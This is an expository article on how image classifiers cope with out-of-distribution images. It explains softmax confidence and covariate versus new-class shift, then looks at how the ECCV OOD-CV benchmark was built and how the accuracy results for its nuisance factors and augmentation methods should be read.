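# Out-of-distribution robustness of image classifiers: the ECCV challenge and why models fail on edge cases

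## What it means for an image to be out of distribution

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "bus", "car" or "motorbike". Developers train a neural network to do this by adjusting its internal weights until its answers match the labels on a large set of pictures. They then measure its accuracy on pictures held back from training. These test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures, so a high score is weaker evidence than it looks that the classifier will work on other pictures. In use, it will eventually receive a picture of a kind the source did not contain, such as a bus lying on its side after a crash. Researchers call such pictures out of distribution (OOD), and they call a classifier robust to the extent that it still labels them correctly.

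The Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Workshop at the 2022 European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) ran a competition in which teams tackled standard vision tasks, including classification, on images that follow a different distribution from the training images. *OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the competition's dataset, which covers ten object classes and sorts its difficult photographs by what is unusual about them: the object's shape, pose or texture, the surroundings, or the weather.

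### From pixels to a label

A classifier with three classes, bus, car and motorbike, receives a photograph of a city bus as a grid of numbers, with three colour values for every pixel. The first and by far the largest part of the network, the backbone, converts this grid into a much shorter list of numbers called features. The network learns these features during training, and one might respond to wheels, another to yellow paint or asphalt. For each class, a final layer multiplies the features by learned weights and adds up the results to give a raw score, called a logit.

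The last step in the sequence, as *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) lays it out, is softmax, a function that turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the bus photograph produces logits of 6, 1 and 0.

| Class | Logit z | exp(z) | Softmax value |
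|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 6 | 403.4 | 0.991 |
| car | 1 | 2.7 | 0.007 |
| motorbike | 0 | 1.0 | 0.002 |

The program returns the class with the largest value, "bus". That value, about 0.99, is its confidence, and users often read it as the probability that the answer is right.

Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. In a classifier for buses, cars and motorbikes, logits of −4, −9 and −10 would give the same three probabilities as 6, 1 and 0, so the output shows how much better "bus" fits than the alternatives but not how well it fits in absolute terms. The probabilities also sum to one over the known classes whatever the picture shows, so the classifier will divide all of its probability among bus, car and motorbike even when the photograph is of a horse. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) gives a real example of a network that had no suitable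 class for a picture of rocks and labelled it "baseball".

*Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) writes the softmax value as the probability of a class given the image *and given that the image belongs to one of the known classes*. The second condition is easy to forget because the output doesn't show whether it holds. In principle, a network could produce three equal logits for the horse and a confidence of one third, the lowest possible with three classes, but in practice its confidence is often high.

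### ImageNet and the IID test set

Much of the research on robustness uses classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 14,197,122 images in the full collection, sorted into 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meaning. Most papers use the 1,000-class subset from ImageNet's annual competition, often written ImageNet-1K. Since 2012, this subset has had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (for checking a model during development) and 100,000 test images. Its classes are fine-grained, including 120 breeds of dog.

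The ImageNet team gathered the pictures by typing each concept's synonyms into several image search engines. To get more variety, they added words from the parent concept ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at each picture next to a definition and voted on whether it contained the object. The number of votes a picture needed varied by class, since people agree more readily on cats than on Burmese cats. The instructions encouraged workers to accept cluttered scenes and partly hidden objects. Even so, the collection depends on which photographs people choose to post, and a search for "school bus" mostly returns upright buses on roads.

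Statisticians treat collecting labelled images as drawing at random from a probability distribution p(x, y), called the training distribution, where x is an image and y its label. Nobody can write this distribution down for photographs; the term stands for whatever the collection procedure tends to produce. A test set is IID (independent and identically distributed) when its images are separate draws from the training distribution, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) accordingly defines the absence of shift as p_train(x, y) = p_test(x, y). ImageNet comes close to this because its organisers collected extra images by the same procedure as the training images and divided them at random into validation and test sets. The random division guarantees only that the validation and test sets share a distribution. The training images were collected earlier, so they share that distribution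 only if the procedure stayed the same.

### Covariate shift and new-class shift

The joint distribution splits into two factors, p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x). The first describes how common each kind of picture is, the second which label goes with a given picture. In *covariate shift* the pictures change and the labelling rule stays put:

p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x), while p_train(y|x) = p_test(y|x).

Statisticians call an input a "covariate". In an example from Valdenegro-Toro (2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*), the training set contains photographs of dogs and the test set contains drawings of dogs. A person would still label the drawings "dog", so the classifier has a correct answer to find.

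Nuisance factors are properties of an image that can change without changing its correct label. Zhao and colleagues derived theirs from the fact that a photograph records a three-dimensional scene whose parts can vary separately. The same car can stand in a different street, face the other way or be painted a different color. Their list of five includes only factors that a human annotator can mark with reasonable effort. A later version of the dataset, *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), adds partial occlusion, where something hides part of the object. What counts as a nuisance also depends on the task. Pose is a nuisance for a program that names objects, but not for one that estimates which way a car is facing.

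*New-class shift*, which much of the literature calls semantic shift, means that the image shows something outside the list of known labels. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines it as training and test label sets with no labels in common, so that p_train(y) = 0 for every label y in the test data. A bicycle is a new class to a network without a bicycle label, even when the photograph is an ordinary daylight street scene like thousands in the training set. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes. An image can have both shifts at once, as a pencil drawing of a bicycle would for this network.

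The type of shift determines what a good classifier should do. Under covariate shift, it should give the correct label, and a tester can count how often it does. When an image belongs to a new class, every label on the list is wrong, so the most useful response is to flag the image as unfamiliar, a task called OOD detection. Valdenegro-Toro warns that detection and generalisation are different problems with very different methods, although both are called "out of distribution".

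### Adversarial perturbations

A classifier can also fail because somebody has worked out how to make it fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe inputs that carry a small, deliberately worst-case change. Their method uses the network's own weights to calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or slightly darker would increase the error, and then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

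η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where η is the change to the image, θ stands for the weights and J for the error that training tries to reduce. In their ImageNet demonstration ε was 0.007, about the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. To a person the two pictures look identical; a panda remains a panda, in the example that *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses, while the network's answer changes to something else.

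An adversarial perturbation works because it is calculated from the network's weights so that the change to each pixel shifts the scores slightly in the same direction. These small shifts add up across many thousands of pixels. Random noise of the same size shifts the scores in both directions, so its effects cancel out on average. Snow on a windscreen is much more like random noise, because it may ruin the picture but isn't fitted to a network's weights.

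Formally, adversarial examples are a form of covariate shift, since the images change and the correct labels do not, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) classify them that way in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. However, an adversarial test looks for the worst image very close to a given one, whereas an OOD test of the ECCV kind measures a classifier's average performance on unusual images that already exist. Some experiments have features of both. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used three-dimensional models of objects to search for poses that made a classifier fail. The classifier recognised a school bus very well from the front but missed it when the bus was flipped over or too close. The search was adversarial, but real buses do sometimes overturn, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places this work on the boundary between the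 two fields.

### Why the training set has to be named

Whether an image is out of distribution (OOD) depends on the training set, so the same image can be OOD for one model and not for another. ImageNet-C, a well-known robustness test, consists of ImageNet pictures with artificial blur, noise and similar damage. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that most of these corruptions are no longer OOD for models trained on huge web-scraped datasets, because those datasets already contain plenty of blurred and badly compressed pictures.

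It can be hard to say which images count as a classifier's training set. Zhao and colleagues define OOD relative to their benchmark's training images, but the classifiers they tested had already been trained on ImageNet, a step known as pre-training. An unusual pose or setting that is absent from the benchmark's training images may well have appeared in ImageNet.

The term "OOD" is also loose because its formal definitions compare distributions, while people commonly apply it to single images. Suppose one training picture in ten thousand shows a bus in snow. A snowy bus that turns up once in ten thousand test pictures is then a rare but valid IID draw, while a test set made up entirely of snowy buses is a covariate shift, even though the training set contained a few. So rarity does not make an image OOD, and there is no sharp line where "rare" ends. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution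 Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to the ancient puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. It notes that a benchmark can treat "African bush elephant" as a new class when "African elephant" is a known one. The paper therefore measures the degree of shift. It separates the features that CLIP (a model that matches pictures with captions) computes for an image into content and style parts, and measures the distance to the nearest image in ImageNet-1K on each part. This gives a grid of eight levels of new-class shift by eight levels of covariate shift.

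Being OOD is also different from being hard. Inception-v3, the classifier that Alcorn and colleagues tested, labels 77.45% of ImageNet test images correctly, so it fails on more than a fifth of images that are as close to IID as the field gets. Conversely, it did far better on ball-like objects than on vehicles across the whole range of poses, presumably because a ball looks much the same from every side, so even an unseen pose resembles the training images.

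Yang and colleagues describe recent work that counts an image as in distribution if the model labels it correctly and as out of distribution (OOD) if it does not. This is a sensible target for catching errors in a working system, but it is useless as a definition for studying robustness, because every model would then have zero accuracy on OOD images.

### Three cases

Return to the classifier with classes for bus, car and motorbike, and suppose that all its training photographs show dry streets.

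A bus in snow is a covariate shift in one nuisance factor, the weather, and the label "bus" remains correct. If the classifier is retrained with a winter's worth of photographs added to its training set, the same picture is in distribution. Whether it is in distribution for a classifier trained on ImageNet depends on which images the search engines returned for the dataset, so nobody can tell without checking the training images.

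A car built for advertising in the shape of a hot dog is a covariate shift in shape, and probably in texture too if the bodywork looks like bread and sausage. It is also an edge case, meaning an unusual picture that a person still labels easily. But it shows a weakness in the definition of covariate shift, which requires p(y|x) to stay the same, because the training data cannot reveal the right label for a kind of picture they do not contain. Agreement among people fixes the label instead, and here nearly everyone would say "car". If the label list had included "hot dog", some annotators might have chosen it, and the correct answer would have become a matter of opinion.

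A tapir is a new class. The classifier will label it a bus, car or motorbike, and counting correct labels is pointless because none exists. Whether an image is clearly a new class depends on the label list. Yang and colleagues imagine showing a cat to a classifier with only two classes, dog and vehicle. According to the label list, the cat is a new class. But the classifier may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is an unfamiliar kind of animal and the change is a covariate shift. When they built a dataset of new classes relative to ImageNet-1K, they left out living things because WordNet's categories for them overlap in ways that its hierarchy does not record. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but is not listed as a parent of "cattle". The ECCV challenge avoids this difficulty because its unusual images all belong to the ten known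 classes, so every one of them has a correct label.

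## How the ECCV challenge collected its edge-case images

*OOD-CV-v2* criticizes several established ways of testing a classifier on unusual images. Researchers can train a network on one dataset and test it on another, but if accuracy falls, they can't tell which difference between the datasets caused it. Software can add noise to ordinary photographs, but it can't easily give a car a new shape or turn it on its side. Researchers can also photograph objects in a laboratory, with full control over pose and background, but only for a limited number of objects. Zhao and colleagues wanted real photographs with a record of what is unusual in each one. They first called the dataset ROBIN, and a 2022 workshop abstract still has that name in its text and OOD-CV in its title.

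### Ten classes from PASCAL3D+

The team took their training images from PASCAL3D+. Xiang, Mottaghi and Savarese (*Beyond PASCAL*) built this collection from 8,505 photographs in PASCAL VOC 2012, an older object-recognition benchmark, and 22,394 from ImageNet. They covered only the 12 PASCAL classes of rigid objects, because estimating the pose of something that bends, such as a cat, was still an open problem.

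Every object in PASCAL3D+ comes with a 3D pose, which annotators had to work out from a single flat photograph. They did this with the help of computer models from a public online library. For a car, an annotator picked the closest of several models (a sedan, an SUV, a hatchback and so on) and turned it on screen until it lined up with the photograph. The annotator then marked where certain landmarks on the model, mostly corners, appeared in the picture. From these marks a program calculated the camera position by minimising

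Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̃ᵢ‖² over R and t.

Here x̃ᵢ is the point the annotator marked for landmark i, and xᵢ is the point where the model's landmark would appear if the camera's position were given by the rotation R and the translation t. The best-fitting position gives the angle around the object, the angle above or below it, and the distance. For each object, PASCAL3D+ records this viewpoint and the best-fitting model, and the OOD-CV team later used both.

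The organisers kept ten of the 12 classes: aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bus, car, chair, dining table, motorbike, sofa and train. They dropped "bottle" and "television" because they couldn't find enough unusual photographs of either for every nuisance factor. The remaining classes are seven kinds of vehicle and three of furniture, so results on the benchmark may not carry over to animals or food.

### The nuisance factors

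Zhao and colleagues labelled five factors. Shape is the object's geometry, as in the car built like a hot dog. Pose is the angle from which the camera views it. Texture is the look of the object's surface, context is whatever surrounds it, and weather covers conditions such as snow, fog and rain. The second version of the dataset adds occlusion, which the organisers of the OOD-CV challenge (2022) had already named in their description of the test set.

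This list omits many things that spoil photographs, including poor lighting, motion blur and camera faults. *OOD-CV-v2* cites a road-scene benchmark whose ten hazards include overexposure and interior reflections.

### Searching the web and filtering by hand

The context, texture and weather images all come from the web. The team searched for the name of a class together with a word that might bring up something odd, such as "car+hotdog" or "motorbike+batman". They used Google for the first version and added Chinese searches on Baidu for the second. They then sorted the results by nuisance factor and removed by hand any photographs that had no real shift or more than one.

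This procedure can find an unusual image only if somebody thought to search for it, somebody else had photographed it, and the search engine ranked it high enough to be noticed. A motorbike made to look like Batman's is likely to meet all three conditions. A bicycle that is hard to make out because of how it leans against a fence is unlikely to meet them, although a classifier in use may encounter many more such cases. The annotators then decided how odd an image had to be to stay in the dataset. As a result, the proportions in the dataset have no known relation to how often such cases occur, and nobody can convert a score on it into an expected failure rate on the road.

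A clear advantage of this method is that people chose the images without being guided by any classifier's mistakes, so a network's poor results on them can't be attributed to the builders selecting images that a similar network had already failed on.

### Cleaning the training set

A photograph of a snowy bus is a poor test of out-of-distribution robustness if the training set also contains snowy buses. Three annotators therefore checked all the training data from PASCAL3D+ and removed images that looked too much like the unusual test images. *OOD-CV-v2* keeps 12,419 photographs from PASCAL3D+, with 8,532 for training and 3,887 for the IID test set. The original collection had 30,899, but part of the reduction comes from the two dropped classes.

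This step makes the shift real, but it also makes the training set less varied than one a developer would normally collect. An ordinary collection of bus photographs would include a few in snow, and this step removes them. The benchmark therefore measures how well a classifier handles snow when it has been trained on no examples of it. This is reasonable to measure, but it is a harsher test than most systems face in use.

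The annotators did not clean the ImageNet data used to pre-train the classifiers. Most of PASCAL3D+ comes from ImageNet, so pre-training may have included some of the images the annotators removed.

### Labels, boxes and poses

The ECCV challenge also had tracks for object detection and 3D pose estimation, so each new photograph needed a box around the object and a 3D pose as well as a class name. Annotators drew the box, then found the pose with a slightly modified version of the PASCAL3D+ tool by choosing a 3D model and marking its landmarks. The team hired three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers per image to draw boxes on the images added in the second version. Each worker needed at least 5,000 approved annotations and an approval rate above 98%. At least two other annotators checked every annotation before an image entered the dataset.

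The boxes also affect classification, because *OOD-CV-v2* cropped each picture to the box around the object before giving it to a classifier. Much of what makes a context image unusual lies outside that box. If a photograph shows a boat on a city street, the classifier receives only the boat and the bits of street that fit inside the box. A classification score for context therefore reflects a smaller change of surroundings than the whole photograph shows.

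### Unusual poses and shapes by withholding the usual ones

For pose and shape, the team used PASCAL3D+ as well as web searches. PASCAL3D+ gives a viewpoint and a best-fitting 3D model for each object, so they could choose which viewpoints and models to include in the training set and reserve the others for testing. They biased the training set until it no longer overlapped with the test set in pose or shape. A hypothetical example would be training on aeroplanes photographed from the side and testing on aeroplanes photographed from below, or training on airliners and testing on fighters. They then enlarged these test sets with photographs from the web.

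Images that enter the test set this way are out of distribution only because the team withheld similar images from training. People would not ordinarily call a fighter an edge case, and a different split of the same photographs would have put it in the training set. This kind of split tests whether a classifier trained on some types of aeroplane can recognise others. The hot-dog car is a more extreme case because it resembles no usual type of car. Both kinds of image belong to the shape category.

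Some gaps in the training data arise without a deliberate split. Xiang and colleagues found very few photographs of sofas from behind in PASCAL3D+, because most sofas stand against a wall, which makes such photographs rare elsewhere too. The dataset's pictures of televisions were also mostly frontal views.

It is hard to tell how many of the pose and shape images were newly collected and how many came from PASCAL3D+. *OOD-CV-v2* describes 7,983 images as newly collected and annotated, which is the total number of its context, pose, shape, texture and weather test images. But it also says that the pose and shape sets began with images that the team split off from PASCAL3D+.

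### Pasted occluders

The team made the occlusion images digitally by cutting people, animals and plants out of MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and pasting them over pictures of objects from the ten classes. Some of the pasted figures cover 40–60% of the object. Others cover 20–40% of the background, to resemble the clutter of a real scene.

This fits poorly with the purpose of the dataset. *OOD-CV-v2* lists artificial occlusion among the limited methods of earlier benchmarks and argues that results on artificial corruptions carry over poorly to real scenes, but it takes its pasting method from the paper it cites as an example of artificial occlusion. A pasted person may be the wrong size for the scene or lit from the wrong side, and the cut-out may have an unnaturally sharp outline. A classifier's errors on such a picture could come from the missing half of the car or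 from these traces of editing. Occlusion images make up 5,779 of the 13,762 unusual test images in the second version, or 42%, so an average over all of them depends heavily on edited pictures.

Pasting lets the team set how much of the object is hidden, which they cannot do with a web search. But the team also covered part of the background, so they changed more than one thing at a time. Otherwise, pasting would be the cleanest way to make a single change, since the photograph underneath stays the same.

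Occlusion may also be familiar to a classifier trained on these photographs. Xiang and colleagues found that another object or the edge of the picture hides more than a third of the landmarks on 65% of the chairs and 66% of the sofas in the PASCAL photographs. (The ImageNet photographs mostly show whole objects in the centre.) Unless the annotators removed all such pictures, the training set already contains many partly hidden chairs. The unfamiliar part would then be the kind of object hiding the chair, such as a pasted zebra instead of a table.

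### The size of the two versions

Zhao and colleagues newly collected 2,632 of the 13,297 images in the first version, or about 52 for each combination of nuisance factor and class. The annotation took them more than 650 hours. The second version has 26,181 images, including the 7,983 new ones, and *OOD-CV-v2* reports an average of 229 per combination. Without the pasted images, the average is about 160, so the number of real unusual photographs roughly tripled.

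At about 15 minutes per image, the 7,983 photographs took around 2,000 hours. Some published figures don't match this. *OOD-CV-v2* also reports 6,557 additional images and 1,600 additional hours, but the two totals for new photographs differ by only 5,351, which would take about 1,340 hours at the same pace.

The number of images varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. The first version had only four context images of buses and no weather images of chairs, dining tables or sofas, which are rarely outdoors. The team kept searching for images of classes with fewer than average, and the second version had 289 context images of buses, but the gaps in the furniture classes were harder to fill.

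| Nuisance factor | Test images in the second version | Class with fewest | Class with most | Share showing furniture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 1,643 | dining table (29) | bus (289) | 25% |
| Pose | 1,426 | dining table (41) | car (242) | 14% |
| Shape | 2,250 | boat (93) | chair (594) | 40% |
| Texture | 1,382 | car (58) | chair (302) | 51% |
| Weather | 1,282 | sofa (12) | aeroplane (262) | 6% |
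| Occlusion | 5,779 | sofa (75) | car (1,804) | 18% |

There are 12 images of sofas in bad weather, so one mistake changes the accuracy for that combination by more than eight percentage points. Half of the texture images show furniture, but hardly any of the weather images do (last column). If chairs are harder to classify than aeroplanes, classifiers will score lower on texture than on weather even when strange surfaces and snow reduce accuracy equally. A fair comparison between two nuisance factors would have to use the same classes for both.

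### Does each image differ in one nuisance only?

The dataset's main advantage is that it isolates the causes of a classifier's errors. The organisers of the OOD-CV challenge say each test example differs from the training data in one specific nuisance factor, and they banned outside training data partly to keep this true. If this holds, a low score on weather images means that the weather caused the errors.

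The claim that each image varies in only one factor cannot be literally true of many photographs. Heavy snow turns the road white, which changes the context, and settles on the roof of a car, which changes the texture. It may also hide the wheels. A search for "motorbike+batman" will return motorbikes with both unusual bodywork and unusual paint. *OOD-CV-v2* says more modestly, in describing the filtering, that the team tried to keep images that vary *significantly* in only one factor. People can judge that well enough for conspicuous factors, but they are likely to overlook low resolution or a cropped bumper, because neither stops them from recognising a car.

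Some evidence that this happened comes from Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), who compared OOD-CV's weather photographs with artificial ones in *CNS-Bench*. They used an image generator to make pictures of the same ten classes in gradually heavier snow, rain or fog. They then trained a ResNet-50, a widely used type of network, on OOD-CV's training set and tested it on both collections. Its accuracy on the generated pictures stayed at around 95% in light weather and began to fall only in heavier weather, dropping most in fog. Even in the heaviest weather, its accuracy remained above the 68.4% it achieved on the real weather photographs.

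Dünkel and colleagues hypothesize that the real photographs contain strong nuisances besides weather, such as poor image quality, small size and noise. They show examples in which a vehicle is only partly in the frame or has something in front of it, but they did not count how many of the photographs have such problems.

Another explanation is that the generated pictures are easy to classify. In the experiments of *OOD-CV-v2*, a ResNet-50 correctly labels only about 84% of the ordinary IID photographs, which contain no unusual weather. The two teams trained their networks differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that part of the gap between 95% and 68% is unrelated to the content of the weather photographs. An image generator may tend to draw a whole, typical bus in the middle of the picture, which a network can recognise even through heavy snow.

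Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to sort 500 of the weather photographs by type of weather. The results give some further evidence for the hypothesis.

| Weather according to CLIP | Photographs | Accuracy of the ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% |
| Unknown | 129 | 66.7% |

CLIP labelled about a quarter of the photographs "unknown", which according to Dünkel and colleagues tends to happen whenever there is slight doubt. The network did about as well on these as on the rain pictures, and slightly worse than on the snow pictures. One would expect it to do better on the unknown pictures if weather alone caused the errors. This is only a hint that weather isn't the sole cause, because the groups are small and some of the unknown pictures may well show bad weather that CLIP failed to recognise.

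Jesslen, Theobalt and Kortylewski worked on both *CNS-Bench* and *OOD-CV-v2*. They know *OOD-CV-v2*, the older dataset, well and had little reason to disparage it, except that its faults help justify the new one.

Even a modest amount of mixing would distort the results, because *OOD-CV-v2* finds that two shifts together can lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. If a third of the snow photographs also showed a car from an odd angle, they would produce more than a third of the errors, and the benchmark would count all those errors under weather. It is therefore safest to read a weather score as accuracy on photographs whose most noticeable oddity is the weather, and to trust large differences in score between nuisance factors more than small ones.

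## Which changes to an image hurt classifiers most

The organisers ran the same basic experiment on both versions of their dataset. They took a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on the challenge's training images. They cropped every picture to the box around the object, scaled it to 224 by 224 pixels and measured how often the network's top-scoring class was correct. They measured this separately for each nuisance factor, so the results show which changes reduced the network's accuracy most, at least on these photographs.

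| Test images | Version 1 accuracy | Fall from IID | Version 2 accuracy | Fall from IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 85.2% | – | 83.9% | – |
| Context | 78.7% | 6.5 | 65.1% | 18.8 |
| Texture | 76.2% | 9.0 | 67.6% | 16.3 |
| Pose | 73.8% | 11.4 | 76.1% | 7.8 |
| Shape | 73.2% | 12.0 | 68.7% | 15.2 |
| Weather | 69.2% | 16.0 | 71.5% | 12.4 |
| Occlusion | – | – | 58.5% | 25.4 |

Every shift lowered accuracy in both versions, but their order of severity changed. In version 1, context was the mildest of the five shifts and weather was the worst. In version 2, context was the worst of the same five and weather was the second mildest, after pose.

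Zhao and colleagues took the version 1 results as a sign that the network makes little use of an object's surroundings and relies more on the overall gist of the picture, which bad weather disturbs. The version 2 results would have suggested nearly the opposite. The new order of the five factors also held for MobileNetV3-Large, a smaller and more efficient network, though it scored several points lower than ResNet-50 throughout version 2.

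For these results, the tables in *OOD-CV-v2* are a better source than its prose. The prose repeats some figures from the first paper, such as a fall from 85.2% to 73.8% for pose, and gives the fall for occlusion as 15.4 points when the accuracies in the table differ by 25.4.

### Is the new order just luck?

If a network has a true accuracy p on some kind of picture, its measured accuracy on n randomly drawn pictures has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). Version 1 has 2,632 new photographs, or about 526 per factor. At the accuracy measured for context, this gives

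√(0.787 × 0.213 / 526) ≈ 0.018.

A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about ±3.5 points. The range for context is ±3.8 in version 1, which had only 444 context photographs, and ±2.3 in version 2, which had 1,643. For the difference between the two context scores, the range is about ±4.5. The actual difference is 13.6 points, or six standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance in sampling the photographs. Chance could easily explain the small rises for pose and weather, and the order of shape, pose and texture in version 1, where their scores are within three points of each other.

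The organisers also changed their training recipe between versions, including a much higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). But accuracy on IID photographs fell by only 1.3 points, so the new recipe could explain the result for context only if it hurt accuracy on context changes in particular.

The change in the mix of classes is a better explanation for the fall in accuracy from 78.7% to 65.1%. Buses and chairs made up 21 of the 444 context photographs in version 1 (5%) and 540 of the 1,643 in version 2 (33%). If accuracy on the other classes had stayed at 78.7%, accuracy on buses and chairs would have had to be about 37% to produce the lower total. That seems very low for a ten-class problem, so the mix probably explains only part of the fall. Harder photographs presumably explain the rest. The team used new search terms and a second search engine, and must also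 have removed or relabelled some older pictures, because the number of context images of dining tables fell from 59 to 29.

The standard error assumes random draws from one fixed population, which here means the images that a particular set of searches and annotators would produce. Version 2 sampled a different population under the same name. The context result changed by 13.6 points between versions, more than the 9.5-point gap between the best and worst of the five factors in version 1. A ranking from one collection therefore shows which of its folders is hardest, but is only weak evidence about unusual contexts or bad weather in general. Collecting more pictures in the same way would shrink the standard error without fixing this problem.

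Later experiments on OOD-CV photographs also give no consistent order. *A Bayesian Approach to OOD Robustness in Image Classification* (Kaushik, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2024) compared 15 methods, most of which adapt a network to unlabelled pictures that show the shift. Context was hardest for nine methods, weather for four, texture and shape for one each, and pose for none. These results come from the same pool of photographs, so they can't replace tests on new collections, but they show that the order also depends on the method.

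### How strong is each shift?

Even in a perfect collection, which change hurts classifiers most would depend on how large each change is. Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *NOVUM*, tested a ResNet-50 on ordinary PASCAL3D+ photographs with and without pasted occluders. It labelled 99.3% correctly with no occluders, 93.8% with 20–40% of the object covered, 77.8% with 40–60% covered and 45.2% with 60–80% covered. The lightest occlusion lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, less than any shift in the organisers' results, and the heaviest lowered it by 54. Occlusion comes last in version 2 partly because the organisers chose to cover 40–60% of many objects.

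Snow and odd shapes have no such natural scale, so there is no obvious way to decide whether a car in a blizzard is as unusual as a car shaped like a hot dog. Dünkel and colleagues avoid the problem by generating each shift at several strengths. Snow lowered accuracy gradually, while cartoon style made the network fail on many pictures at one particular strength. They suggest that the network may have switched its answer to "comic book", which is an ImageNet class.

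### Training on altered images

One common remedy is data augmentation, which means altering the training pictures so that the network sees more variety. The organisers tried several methods:

- *Style transfer* repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting. The outlines mostly survive, but the colours and surface patterns change.
- *AugMix* applies several random chains of simple edits, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of colours, and blends the results with the original.
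- *PixMix* blends the photograph with intricate artificial pictures such as fractals.
- *Adversarial training* adds small worst-case perturbations to the training images.

The table shows how many points each method added to the accuracy of the plain ResNet-50, or took away from it.

| Method | Version | IID | Shape | Pose | Texture | Context | Weather | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
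| AugMix | 1 | +2.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +5.9 | +3.9 | +6.0 | – |
| AugMix | 2 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +1.7 | +3.0 | +1.2 |
| Style transfer | 1 | +1.2 | −0.4 | −1.2 | +2.7 | +0.1 | +4.4 | – |
| Style transfer | 2 | −2.7 | −3.1 | −0.5 | +0.7 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −1.8 |
| Adversarial training | 1 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −2.2 | +1.7 | +1.2 | +3.4 | – |
| PixMix | 2 | +1.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +1.8 | +4.1 | +1.3 |

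Zhao and colleagues used the version 1 results to divide the nuisance factors into those that change an object's appearance (texture, context and weather) and those that change its geometry (shape and pose). Augmentation helped with all three appearance factors, but it had no effect on the geometric ones or made results slightly worse. They attribute this to augmentation altering colours and surfaces while leaving the object's geometry mostly unchanged, so the network isn't trained on new shapes or viewpoints.

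Version 2 supports only part of this explanation. AugMix again did almost nothing for shape and pose, as the explanation predicts. But in version 1 it had raised texture accuracy from 76.2% to 82.1%, its largest gain outside weather, and in version 2 texture accuracy fell slightly, from 67.6% to 67.1%. Style transfer, which changes surface patterns more than any other method on the list, added less than a percentage point on texture and lowered every other score. Only AugMix's benefit for weather, and to a lesser extent context, appeared in both versions. Furniture grew from 16% to 51% of the texture photographs, so the methods may help with painted vehicles but not with patterned chairs. Another possible reason is that the training recipe changed, and separating the two would require running the old recipe on the new photographs.

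The evidence that AugMix helps smaller networks less also became weaker in version 2. In version 1, AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy on weather by 6.0 points and MobileNetV3's by 3.2, a difference the organisers attributed to the smaller network's limited capacity. In version 2, the gains were 3.0 and 3.1 points.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture to detect local patterns and combines them into larger ones over many layers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and calculates how much information each patch should take from the others, so it can relate distant parts of the picture in its early layers. Some earlier studies had found transformers more robust than convolutional networks.

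The organisers replaced ResNet-50 with Swin-T, a transformer of similar size, and trained each network five times. Swin-T did slightly better on IID photographs, but the differences on shifted ones were within the margin of error. That margin was wide in version 1. ResNet-50's accuracy on shape shifts had an uncertainty of 1.9 points from the training runs alone, so the test could have missed a modest advantage. *OOD-CV-v2* reports much smaller margins and reaches the same conclusion.

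Jesslen and colleagues got a very different result on OOD-CV. They fine-tuned four standard networks for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) to estimate pose as well as class. The last row shows their own network, NOVUM.

| Network | Type | Context | Pose | Shape | Texture | Weather | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 45.1% | 61.2% | 55.2% | 48.3% | 47.3% | 51.4% |
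| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 53.6% | 61.2% | 60.8% | 57.2% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 57.8% | 67.3% | 61.0% | 54.7% | 54.5% | 59.0% |
| Swin-T | transformer | 63.0% | 71.4% | 65.9% | 61.4% | 59.6% | 64.2% |
| NOVUM | convolutional, with 3D models | 85.3% | 88.1% | 83.6% | 90.1% | 82.8% | 85.2% |

Swin-T leads ResNet-50 by almost 13 points in this table. However, the same ResNet-50 design averages about 70% on these five factors in *OOD-CV-v2*, over 18 points more than here. The set-up made a bigger difference than the choice between a convolutional network and a transformer, so it is hard to attribute Swin-T's lead to its architecture.

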